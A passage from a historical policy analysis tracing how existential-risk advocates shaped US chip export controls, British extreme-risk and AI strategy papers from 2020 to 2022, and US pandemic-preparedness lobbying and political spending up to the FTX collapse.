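- For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed.
- For NAND flash, which stores data, it was 128 layers or more.

Officials would by default refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies, and would decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinationals. A temporary licence let firms continue limited manufacturing in China of items for use elsewhere, to reduce the shock to supply chains.

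Nvidia had the most to lose from the limits on chips, since the A100 and H100 were then its leading products for AI. Officials had privately told the company in August that both would need licences. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China in response to the rule, the A800 and H800, but the government banned those in October 2023. Nvidia's revenue from China still nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

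### What came from the proposals and what came from earlier controls

The rule's provisions on chipmaking equipment closely resembled what Khan and the Commission had recommended, but its ban on leading AI chips resembled their work less. The goal of Khan's 2020 paper was to keep China dependent on chips from democracies, which required letting China buy them. By 2021, WIRED reports, some officials had decided that dependence was no longer enough, because a Chinese developer could buy the best American chips and train a powerful model with them. Chhabra's paper had proposed joint terms for selling leading chips, which could have been much milder than a ban.

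CSET's writers and the Commission had also wanted allies to act together, but Biden's officials went ahead alone after months of negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands without an agreement. The two allies agreed to follow in January 2023. The advocates' ideas went into the rule, but officials, including several of the advocates themselves, changed them substantially.

Trump's first administration had supplied most of the legal tools. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. This had less effect than officials had hoped, because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which gives the United States authority over goods made anywhere in the world using American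 technology or know-how. This allowed it to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

These measures targeted named companies or one exceptional type of machine. The 2022 rule applied to all of China and was aimed at AI and supercomputing in particular. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security from spring 2022, nevertheless considered it a continuation. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he described a "continuity of action" between Trump's first term and Biden's presidency.

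### The reasons officials gave

The government publicly justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. Officials said China used the restricted items to produce advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. They did not mention human extinction or loss of human control over AI.

Estevez has given much the same military explanation since leaving office. He expected AI to improve the command of forces, logistics and autonomous weapons, and he wanted American troops to be better equipped than any adversary. According to WIRED, he did not need to know whether AI was about to reach a decisive threshold, because military planners would prefer a less advanced opponent either way.

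Some of his colleagues had other concerns. Several former officials told WIRED that they had explicitly considered AGI and the possibility that a powerful system could be used to develop still more powerful ones, which would multiply the lead of whoever had it first. Others worried about narrower dangers such as propaganda, automated hacking and engineered biological weapons. Another group pointed to reports that a Chinese supercomputer had helped develop hypersonic missiles, a worry that did not depend on AI.

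These memories need some care, because the officials spoke in 2025, when AI had become a central subject of world politics and an early interest in AGI made them look far-sighted. By then Chhabra led national-security policy at Anthropic, an AI company, and Khan worked at a think tank. Still, the AGI explanation comes from people who took part, and they had not used it to argue for the policy in 2022. Ideas about transformative AI therefore probably affected at least a few of the people who designed the rule.

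Those ideas differ from longtermism. An official who fears that China will build AGI first is concerned about the balance of power between two states, perhaps within a decade. A longtermist may share that fear, or may worry more that a race between the two countries will lead one of them to release a misaligned system. Open Philanthropy had raised the second concern in its case for CSET, yet Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the Commission's goal of a two-generation lead.

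Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, rejects the military explanation and believes the controls were always about economic competition. He was not among the officials who wrote the 2022 rule, so this is his interpretation of the officials' motives. People concerned with economic competition were a third group with reason to support the controls, whatever they believed about AGI.

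### The claim that longtermists were behind the controls

The socialist magazine Jacobin made the boldest claim of longtermist influence in Washington. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that public documents show that longtermists were "key players" in Biden's decision. He named Schmidt, several people at CSET and RAND, and Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who had run for Congress. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) added that think tanks linked to effective altruism had easy access to the White House and had used it to present AI as a new arms race.

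Some effective altruists accepted part of this. In an online discussion of Davis's article, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one participant agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and was fairly concerned about the increase in tension with China. The same participant doubted that Schmidt was a longtermist, and thought Schmidt saw AI somewhat like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its competitors. Another objected that longtermists could not keep disowning people whenever their actions looked harmful. A third answered that a person can worry about existential risk from AI without being a longtermist. None of them claimed inside knowledge of the decision, but the concession about CSET carries some weight because it was unwelcome to effective altruists.

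Davis is right that CSET's former staff were in the relevant offices. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the controls through, and a former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". The case is weaker for RAND. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and Matheny was still at the White House that spring, when he and Chhabra explained their plans to Estevez over breakfast. Any contribution Matheny made to Biden's decision was as a government official, before he joined RAND.

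The word "longtermists" is harder to defend. Matheny had the clearest connection to the study of existential risk, and CSET's funder shared that concern. But working at CSET did not make someone a longtermist, any more than joining the APPG for Future Generations did. Chhabra, whom officials describe as a main architect of the controls, gives national security as his reason for supporting them.

The United States would probably have restricted chipmaking equipment further even without CSET and with different people in the relevant posts. Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological and economic competition with China, though he wanted the controls themselves to be narrow. Sullivan backed the plan, Republicans in Congress asked for more, and the earlier action against Huawei and SMIC gave officials a precedent. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials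 hurry, though one former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises.

Rivalry alone explains the rule's breadth less easily. Estevez recalled that White House staff wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department preferred a more tailored approach. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". When officials revised the rule in 2023, her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and three other departments rejected this. A different White House team might therefore have controlled the equipment but let Nvidia keep selling a slightly weaker chip. The strongest argument for CSET's influence is that the people it had brought together made the controls wider and quicker, and extended them to AI chips across the whole of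 China.

Estimating CSET's share of the credit would be misleading here, because the estimate would count Khan's paper of April 2020 but not his work on the same idea at the National Security Council a year later. The usual distinction between those who press for a policy and those who decide it had largely disappeared. Open Philanthropy had paid for an institution that would train future officials, and the institution succeeded in placing people in government. By the funder's own reasoning, it is uncertain whether this also reduced the danger from AI, because the controls may have slowed a rival while making an arms race worse.

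### The controls in late 2026

The core of the 2022 policy survives, but Trump has allowed some sales that Biden's officials would have refused. In December 2025 he approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above Biden's limits, to selected Chinese customers, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. On 16 November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s. The same rule formally repealed the never-enforced worldwide chip controls that Biden had introduced in his last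 days in office.

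## Covid-19 and extreme risks in British strategy papers, 2020 to 2022

The British government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious security risks for a decade before Covid-19, but its strategy for pandemic influenza included no plan for a lockdown. Researchers who studied human extinction could now argue that officials had misjudged one disaster and might be misjudging others. From 2020 the researchers made costed proposals based on this argument, and by the end of 2022 ministers had published several strategy papers that resembled the proposals in places.

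### How officials ranked risks before the pandemic

The National Security Risk Assessment, or NSRA, is the government's internal ranking of risks, and its public version is the National Risk Register. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office, was responsible for the assessment when Covid-19 struck. For each risk, officials in a lead department described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version of the event that left out variants they thought too unlikely to plan for. They scored the scenario for its likelihood over the next two years and for the harm it would do. The scores let ministers compare a flood with a terrorist attack, and local emergency planners used the results in their own assessments.

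This method can lead planners to overlook a rare disaster. Suppose a disease that would kill a million people in Britain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in any given year. Over two years the chance is about 1 in 500, which a planner might reasonably set aside. Over a century it is nearly 1 in 10. Even over two years, the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths, the same as for a disaster certain to kill 2,000 people.

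The choice of scenario matters just as much. The 2017 National Risk Register listed pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, separately from emerging infectious diseases, with up to 100. Covid-19 belonged in the second category. Few outsiders could challenge such choices because the full assessment was confidential.

Hilton and Baylon of the APPG for Future Generations criticised the NSRA in a 2020 research paper for CSER. Ord's *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk* (2021) reprinted their main points. They objected that officials excluded low-probability and emerging risks, gave too much weight to recent events and made too little use of outside experts. They also objected that nobody was responsible for checking whether departments' plans were adequate. Ord added the example of volcanic ash. Officials included it in the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions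 in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had long suggested the danger. Hilton and Baylon still considered British risk management good by international standards.

Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023, when the Lords debated the subject. That was more than 2,000 times the register's upper figure for deaths from a new disease. The opening speaker recalled the Secretariat's director telling peers that other governments regarded the NSRA as a "gold standard" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

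Covid-19 only partly supports the advocates' criticism. Officials already ranked a pandemic as a top-tier risk, so they had not dismissed it as too unlikely. But they had expected influenza and assumed that an outbreak of any other new disease would stay small. Their error is good evidence that they planned for a narrow range of scenarios and faced weak outside challenge, but weaker evidence that they were biased against rare events.

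### A Lords committee on risk

Members of the House of Lords can propose subjects for one-off inquiries, and a committee of senior members recommends which subjects the House should take up. On 15 October 2020 the House appointed twelve peers to the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning.

The APPG's claim to credit for the committee rests mainly on its own account of its work, though the committee's membership makes the claim more plausible. The members included Martin Rees, an officer of the APPG, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary and a visiting researcher at CSER. But the chair, Lord Arbuthnot, had his own interest in rare disasters. As chair of the Commons Defence Committee, he had led an inquiry into electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electrical equipment over a wide area.

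*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, linked the committee's creation to the "global upheaval" of Covid-19. But the pandemic does not fully explain the committee's broad remit, because the Lords had already set up a separate committee on Covid-19's long-term effects. The APPG probably made an inquiry into other kinds of disaster more likely, though Parliament would almost certainly have examined risk planning in some form without the group.

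The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, researchers at CSER explained how they classified extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. Cassidy Nelson, who studied biosecurity at the Future of Humanity Institute, testified in person. With so many contributors, giving evidence offered only modest access. Committee members had much rarer access, reading a confidential version of the NSRA and holding two private conversations with the responsible ministers about how to change it.

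### Toby Ord's three lines of defence

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed proposal. In his 2020 book *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk at 1 in 10 from AI not aligned with human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He included these figures in his written evidence to the Lords, noting that they were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ.

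Ord wanted the government to manage extreme risks with the "three lines of defence" model, which banks and other companies often use. The model divides responsibility for risk among the managers who deal with it every day, a central team that checks the managers, and independent auditors. For the first line, he proposed eight small units inside departments, with 24 civil servants in all.

| Unit | Proposed home | Main work | Staff | Annual cost |
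|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Business department | Safety research, tracking AI progress, recruiting experts | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or its new agency | Biological weapons, defences against new diseases | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | Warming of more than six degrees | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | Keeping AI out of nuclear command, disaster exercises | 3 | £272,000 |
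| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, cyber-attacks | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Reforming the NSRA and spending rules | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | Nuclear inspections, a treaty on risks to humanity | 2 | £172,000 |

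A Chief Risk Officer with a staff of ten would form the second line. The officer could assign a risk to a minister, hold the minister to account for it and check whether departments' plans were good enough. The officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and the chair of an oversight committee. Ord thought reporting to both would give the officer some independence from politicians. The office would also test how vulnerable the country was to each risk, which the NSRA's scores for likelihood and impact did not show.

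The third line was to be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government. Its 13 staff would examine the government's plans and advise the Chief Risk Officer on changes. Ord and colleagues later suggested funding it with an endowment so that ministers could not weaken it by cutting its budget.

Ord put the cost of the three lines at £4.12 million a year and the cost of the first projects at £4.14 million, for a total of £8.26 million. More than half of the project money would go on AI, mostly to recruit experts into government.

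Ord's evidence to the Lords differed from the version that the Future of Humanity Institute published. *Three lines of defence* makes the second line a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, which would have placed the job within the existing security system. He also told peers that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that around 20 experts had expressed interest in working for the new bodies. The offer made the plan cheaper and easier to staff. It also meant that people who already shared Ord's concerns might pay for, and work in, an institute whose job was to give the government independent advice.

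### *Future Proof* and its price list

On 2 June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published *Future Proof*, which combined Ord's plan with requests on AI, biosecurity and research. Angus Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, had worked in the private office of the international development secretary. Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a consultant in the Cabinet Office. CLTR lists research on existential risk among its inspirations, along with private-sector risk management and some ideas from effective altruism.

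The timing suited the advocates because they could contribute to plans that ministers had already decided to write. In a launch statement from the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer pointed out that the government had promised an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review, and asked ministers to put extreme risks "at the very heart" of all three.

Ord and colleagues rated the government's attention to each subject by colour. Biosecurity got the worst rating, between amber and red. AI and risk management were amber, and research was between green and amber. Climate change and nuclear security had no separate chapters because officials already gave them more attention.

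On biosecurity, they wanted one body to prepare for every biological threat, including laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. They also asked the government to require DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, and to offer a £3 million prize for progress in clinical metagenomics. This technique sequences the genetic material of every organism in a patient's sample and compares the results with a database of known pathogens, so it can detect a disease that no doctor thought to test for. At the start of 2020, it would have identified the new virus as a relative of SARS. They estimated that a test would cost about £100.

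Their AI requests included £600,000 a year to monitor progress in the field, £1.5 million to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, and £200,000 to test government systems for faults. They also asked Britain to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and to persuade other countries to do the same. They complained that the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no system in development anywhere would qualify.

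The largest sum, £35 million a year, was for computing power. Academics could not afford the machines that companies used to train advanced AI, so the government would provide some free for socially beneficial projects and research on safety and alignment. Some requests needed no direct spending, such as changing how the Treasury values future benefits. Officials discounted benefits by 3.5% a year, so a benefit worth £1 million in 30 years counted as about £356,000 today. The rate fell for more distant years, and the advocates wanted it to fall faster.

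The published annual costs add up to £53.4 million, but this counts several projects twice. The £8.3 million for Ord's three lines already included money for AI monitoring, expert recruitment, system testing and a "red team" to look for weaknesses in national plans. Without the duplicates, the total is about £50 million. Some estimates were also very rough. A new authority for the safety of defence software was estimated at £538,000 a year in Ord's paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*.

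Errors of this size hardly affect the central argument. The advocates put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. Spending £50 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of another loss on that scale by 1 in 6,000. But the advocates could not show that their measures would reduce the chance by that much.

*Future Proof* gained attention quickly. A former Conservative cabinet minister, a Liberal Democrat MP and several peers, including Browne and Rees, endorsed it. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it as "required reading" for world leaders. So the advocates had supporters in several parties and could reach the press, though some endorsers had worked with them for years.

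### What the Integrated Review took up

The government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy, in March 2021. In it, ministers promised a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events. They also announced an external review of the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and made red-teaming a priority for reform.

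*Future Proof* came too late to have influenced this text. Ord's evidence to the Lords came early enough to have influenced it, since he wrote it while the Review was still in preparation, and by then he had advised the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. The phrase about catastrophic events is close to the advocates' language, but it is also an obvious one for officials to choose a year into a pandemic.

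Ord and colleagues found it "striking and disappointing" that ministers had barely mentioned laboratory accidents and biological weapons, and they thought the Review "surprisingly light on AI". By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics and AI accounted for most of the existential risk of the coming century. Ministers had thus accepted the general case for resilience, which was clear to everyone after Covid-19, but had taken up far fewer of the ideas that set these advocates apart.

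In 2020 Nelson and her colleague Gregory Lewis proposed a national institute for biological security. That December a joint committee of MPs and peers recommended a similar national centre. The government did not accept the recommendation in its March 2021 reply, and said only that it was working out where responsibility for biosecurity should lie in the long term.

### The Lords report and the government's reply

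In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, the Lords committee agreed with the advocates' main criticisms. It concluded that the NSRA was biased against unlikely but severe risks, dealt badly with disasters that set off others, and was not rigorous enough to justify officials' confidence in it. The committee also objected to the NSRA's secrecy.

The Lords committee's remedy resembled Ord's. It wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would both monitor and audit the government's preparations, merging two of Ord's three lines of defence. The similarity suggests that his evidence had some effect. But Chief Risk Officers are common in business, and the committee also took evidence from companies and insurers, so it could have found the idea elsewhere.

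The committee defined extreme risks more broadly than the advocates did, including events that cause widespread damage at a regional or national level even if the danger is not global. Much of the report is about volunteers, local emergency planning and public information, which *Future Proof* barely covers.

While ministers prepared their reply, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) again asked the government to build AI and biosecurity into its plans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at CSER, so the paper represented both university centres and the think tank.

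Ministers replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. They accepted many recommendations and refused only two, neither of which was among the advocates' main requests. One would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish continuity plans, and the other would have paid volunteers for days of missed work.

In their more important answer, on the Chief Risk Officer, ministers agreed that accountability should be stronger but postponed any decision until after an internal review of crisis management and the public inquiry into Covid-19. They worried that a new official might weaken the responsibility of those already in charge of each risk. Ord had tried to address this by keeping his proposed units inside departments and leaving ministers answerable for them. The Treasury planned to appoint a head of the risk management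 profession by April 2022 as part of a programme to raise standards across the civil service, but Ord wanted an official who could hold a minister to account.

Ministers accepted the need for a new Biological Security Strategy and promised to publish it in 2022. They agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but set no spending target. The clearest new funding was £7.5 million a year for three years, almost the annual cost of Ord's entire scheme. It was for local resilience forums, the groups of councils and emergency services that plan for disasters in each area.

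The Cabinet Office also stated that officials had separately identified many of the improvements the committee recommended, through their own reviews and an audit of preparations for Covid-19. This claim is credible, although governments have an obvious reason to present reforms as their own idea. Ministers had commissioned several reviews of the pandemic response and had committed to a new biosecurity strategy a year before they replied to the Lords. The advocates may have refined these reforms or sped them up, but others were asking for them too.

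### A sentence about non-aligned AGI

In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ministers promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a promise that Covid-19 does not explain. At the time, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, few politicians anywhere discussed the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI.

The wording came from a specialist debate, but the commitment was cautious. It placed the danger in the "long term", and the government could take a risk seriously without acting on it. Ministers turned next to present concerns such as deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. Most of the strategy was about helping British companies and researchers develop and use AI.

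The actions that followed the sentence are better evidence of the advocates' influence. The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two departments, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks. It would consider whether the government had enough technical expertise and how valuable research infrastructure was. Ministers also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly. Three months earlier, *Future Proof* had recommended progress tracking, more technical experts in government and computing power for researchers.

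So many matches in one short passage are unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters had probably read the advocates' work, spoken to them or consulted people with the same concerns. Parts of the passage could have come from other sources. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended public computing resources for researchers, and Britain's AI Council had published an AI roadmap. But neither source explains as well why a strategy for economic growth mentioned non-aligned AGI.

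By the end of 2022, the promises had led to little visible work on AGI, and the government had published no assessment of the long-term risk it had promised to take seriously. The Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy that June, and ministers started a review of the country's computing needs. The defence strategy partly met another of the advocates' requests by promising that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons. *Future Proof* had called for AI to be excluded from the systems around those weapons, but the strategy did not do this.

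In July 2022 ministers published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. They proposed six principles, including safety, security, transparency and fairness, which existing regulators would apply without a new law at first. They wanted regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and officials could easily have counted AGI as a hypothetical risk. A regulator could use the safety principle against a medical device that behaved in ways its makers had not intended. But each regulator covered its own sector, so none had clear responsibility for a general system that might escape human control.

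The AI Strategy officially recognised the advocates' concern but did not make it part of policy. Ministers returned to the subject in 2023, after public interest in AI rose sharply.

### The Resilience Framework

The Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how Whitehall works, examined the wider system in *Managing extreme risks* (2022). More than two years after the first lockdown, it concluded that the government was still not well enough prepared for such risks and needed stronger leadership from the centre. Hilton and Baylon had described the same problem.

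In December 2022 ministers published the resilience strategy they had promised for 2021, the UK Government Resilience Framework, which set out plans up to 2030. They created a Head of Resilience to encourage good practice and set standards. They also promised to give Parliament an annual statement on risks and preparations, assess risks over a longer period, use more than one scenario where that would help, and seek more challenge from outside experts.

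The table compares the advocates' main requests with what the government had written or decided by the end of 2022.

| Request | Official wording or decision | Owner or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer with authority over departments | "Further consideration" in March 2022, then a Head of Resilience | Cabinet Office post, with weaker powers than Ord wanted |
| Independent institute to audit plans for extreme risks | "Further consideration" of the Lords' version | None |
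| NSRA that captures rare and emerging risks | External review, then longer time periods and more scenarios | Cabinet Office |
| One body for all biological threats | No national centre; a new strategy instead | Strategy due in 2022 but still unpublished at the end of the year |
| £600,000 a year to track AI progress | Faster and more precise monitoring | Office for AI, with no specific sum |
| £35 million a year of computing power for research | Review of national computing needs | Review under way, but no fund |
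| No AI in nuclear command and control | Human political control of nuclear weapons | Ministry of Defence, with no ban on AI |

The Head of Resilience is the closest the government came to the Chief Risk Officer Ord had proposed. The new official could issue guidance but could not hold a minister accountable for a neglected risk. Ord had insisted that the officer needed seniority, independence and strong political support, because departments would otherwise put urgent business first.

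The reform of the NSRA went further, because the Cabinet Office already had a process in place and staff who could change it. Hilton and Baylon had identified most of the relevant faults by 2020, and the Lords committee pressed ministers about them privately and publicly. But the Royal Academy of Engineering had also reviewed the method at the government's request, and several hundred officials, academics, parliamentarians and local planners had contributed, so the advocates' share of the credit must be fairly small. It is harder to judge how much difference they made. They may have persuaded the Lords to look beyond pandemics, but after Covid-19 the government would probably have revised the NSRA without them.

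## Campaign money, fellowships and a catastrophic-risk law in Washington, 2021 to 2022

American advocates also hoped that Covid-19 would lead to lasting spending on preparedness, and some of them had far more money than their British counterparts. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported effective altruism, paid for lobbyists, advertising and election campaigns. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows to work in government offices. Meanwhile, two senators, without visible help from either donor, introduced a bill requiring the government to assess the risk of human extinction. A weaker version became law six months later.

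### The lobby for pandemic preparedness

In spring 2021 President Biden asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics, including money for vaccine development and medical stockpiles. Democrats hoped to pass it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority. They held half the seats and relied on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, so they needed every one of their senators to support the bill.

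Sam's brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, ran a non-profit called Guarding Against Pandemics to lobby for the money. In 2021 he told Lee Harris of The American Prospect that he wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For Covid-19, that would have meant a vaccine by about May 2020, seven months before regulators authorised the first one.

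The group appealed for donations that autumn in an EA Forum post, *Guarding Against Pandemics*. It had bought two advertising campaigns for at least $100,000 each and hired the lobbying firm Van Scoyoc. It was also funding a ballot initiative on pandemic research in Denver, which voters rejected in November. The group argued that the problem was important and neglected and that progress was possible, the criteria effective altruists use to compare causes. A government could spend far more on biological threats than any philanthropist, so a small change in a budget might be worth more than a large grant. But the group conceded that there might be no useful way to measure what lobbying and campaign donations achieved.

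According to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), congressional Democrats were reportedly considering cutting $25 billion of the $30 billion the administration had requested. In September Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, announced a preparedness plan costing $65.3 billion, more than double the administration's earlier estimate. But the White House intended to ask Congress for only about $15 billion as a first payment, half its original request.

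The economic case for the spending was strong. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion. If another pandemic cost as much, Lander's whole plan would pay for itself by cutting the chance of one by about 1 in 245.

The political case was much weaker, because few voters were asking for the money. Harris pointed out that $30 billion was less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion that Democrats then hoped to spend, but that a small item with no popular support is easy to cut when a bill has a spending cap. Cuts to benefits for older people would have angered a large and organised group. Twenty Democrats signed a letter asking for the full $30 billion. Bernie Sanders did not sign it, although he chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had supported pandemic funding since at least 2005.

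Sam Bankman-Fried saw the public's lack of interest in preparedness as an opportunity. He told Harris that people had not yet built their political identities around it, and he wanted to fund it quietly before it became another partisan fight. Working quietly may have avoided some opposition, but it also gave members of Congress little reason to defend the money when their leaders needed savings. Senator Joe Manchin, a conservative Democrat, rejected the cost of the whole package. The Inflation Reduction Act, the much smaller bill that passed in August 2022, left out the $30 billion.

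Biden had tried again in March 2022, requesting $88.2 billion over five years (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2023) reported that $81.7 billion was for the health department and its agencies, and the rest for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. Biden asked for mandatory funding, which doesn't depend on annual appropriations, but Congress did not pass the law needed to create it.

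Congress did change how the government organises itself for pandemics. In December 2022 it included much of the PREVENT Pandemics Act in a $1.7 trillion spending package, which passed the Senate by 68 to 29 and the House by 225 to 201, according to AAMC's *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed*. The package created a pandemic office to coordinate the federal response, strengthened public health data collection and set up a trial scheme to help infectious disease doctors repay their loans. But Congress provided no major new funding for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022), and refused a separate $10 billion request for Covid-19.

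Some smaller provisions were close to the concerns of people who study engineered diseases. The House Oversight Democrats' fact sheet *House Democrats Secured Landmark Reforms to Strengthen Pandemic Prevention and Preparedness* lists both training for staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens and reports to Congress when laboratories lose or release them. The health department also had to support research on safer ways to study pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

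Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied on the PREVENT Pandemics Act. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists it among six bills in one of the group's lobbying engagements, alongside the Inflation Reduction Act and several spending bills. The filings name thirteen lobbyists, including former aides to Nancy Pelosi and to the House Republican leadership, so the group could afford people who knew both parties well. The filings do not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether anyone took their advice. Medical schools and many other organisations were working on the same bill, whose sponsor, Patty Murray, chaired the Senate's health committee, so the group probably deserves only a small share of the credit. It failed to get the money, which was its main request.

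### Protect Our Future and the Oregon primary

The brothers also tried to get more supporters of pandemic preparedness elected to Congress. An American can give an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, no more than $5,000 a year, so even a billionaire could not fund one alone. Guarding Against Pandemics therefore asked effective altruists to donate to its PAC. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one.

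NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* describes how the brothers divided the work. Gabe's non-profit vetted candidates from both parties and endorsed those it thought would be "champions" of pandemic prevention. Protect Our Future, a super PAC run by Democratic operatives and funded mainly by Sam, then campaigned for some of the endorsed Democrats but none of the Republicans. Sam had also given $2 million to a PAC that supported candidates friendly to cryptocurrency, and he had testified to Congress on regulating the industry. Politicians who accepted his help could reasonably wonder whether he would raise pandemic prevention or cryptocurrency with them.

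Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, the former Future of Humanity Institute researcher, in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. This was the most the super PAC spent on any candidate, and an extraordinary amount for a House primary. Flynn had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness but had never held elected office. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, spent about another $1 million to support him and angered his rivals by taking sides.

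Flynn lost on 17 May 2022 to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who went on to win the seat. She won about 37% of the vote, and he came second with about 18%, or roughly 13,000 votes. Protect Our Future had spent more than $750 for each vote he received. The advertising made an unknown candidate famous in the district within a few months, and he would probably not have come second without it. It also let opponents present him as the choice of a cryptocurrency billionaire who lived in the Bahamas.

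Other candidates Protect Our Future supported did better. Lucy McBath in Georgia and Maxwell Frost in Florida won their primaries and then their seats, but both might well have won anyway, since McBath was already a member of Congress and Frost had other national backers. Even a member who owed the seat to Protect Our Future could have done little about the $30 billion request, because the winners took office in January 2023, after the Congress that rejected it had ended.

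### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars that it did not have. Prosecutors alleged that Sam Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political donations before the 2022 midterm elections. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Two other FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to make unlawful political contributions.

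Guarding Against Pandemics and Protect Our Future lost their main source of money within days. Research and advocacy groups that had nothing to do with elections were hurt too. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaker for work on the long-term future, had opened only that February. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

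Democrats dropped the $30 billion for preparedness months before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, while he was still one of the party's largest donors, so the collapse does not explain why Congress refused to pay. Congress also passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act six weeks after the company failed. But advocates lost the chance to keep pressing Congress. Guarding Against Pandemics had described donations as a way to build lasting relationships with decision-makers, and few politicians now wanted a relationship with the Bankman-Frieds.

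### Career advice and fellowships

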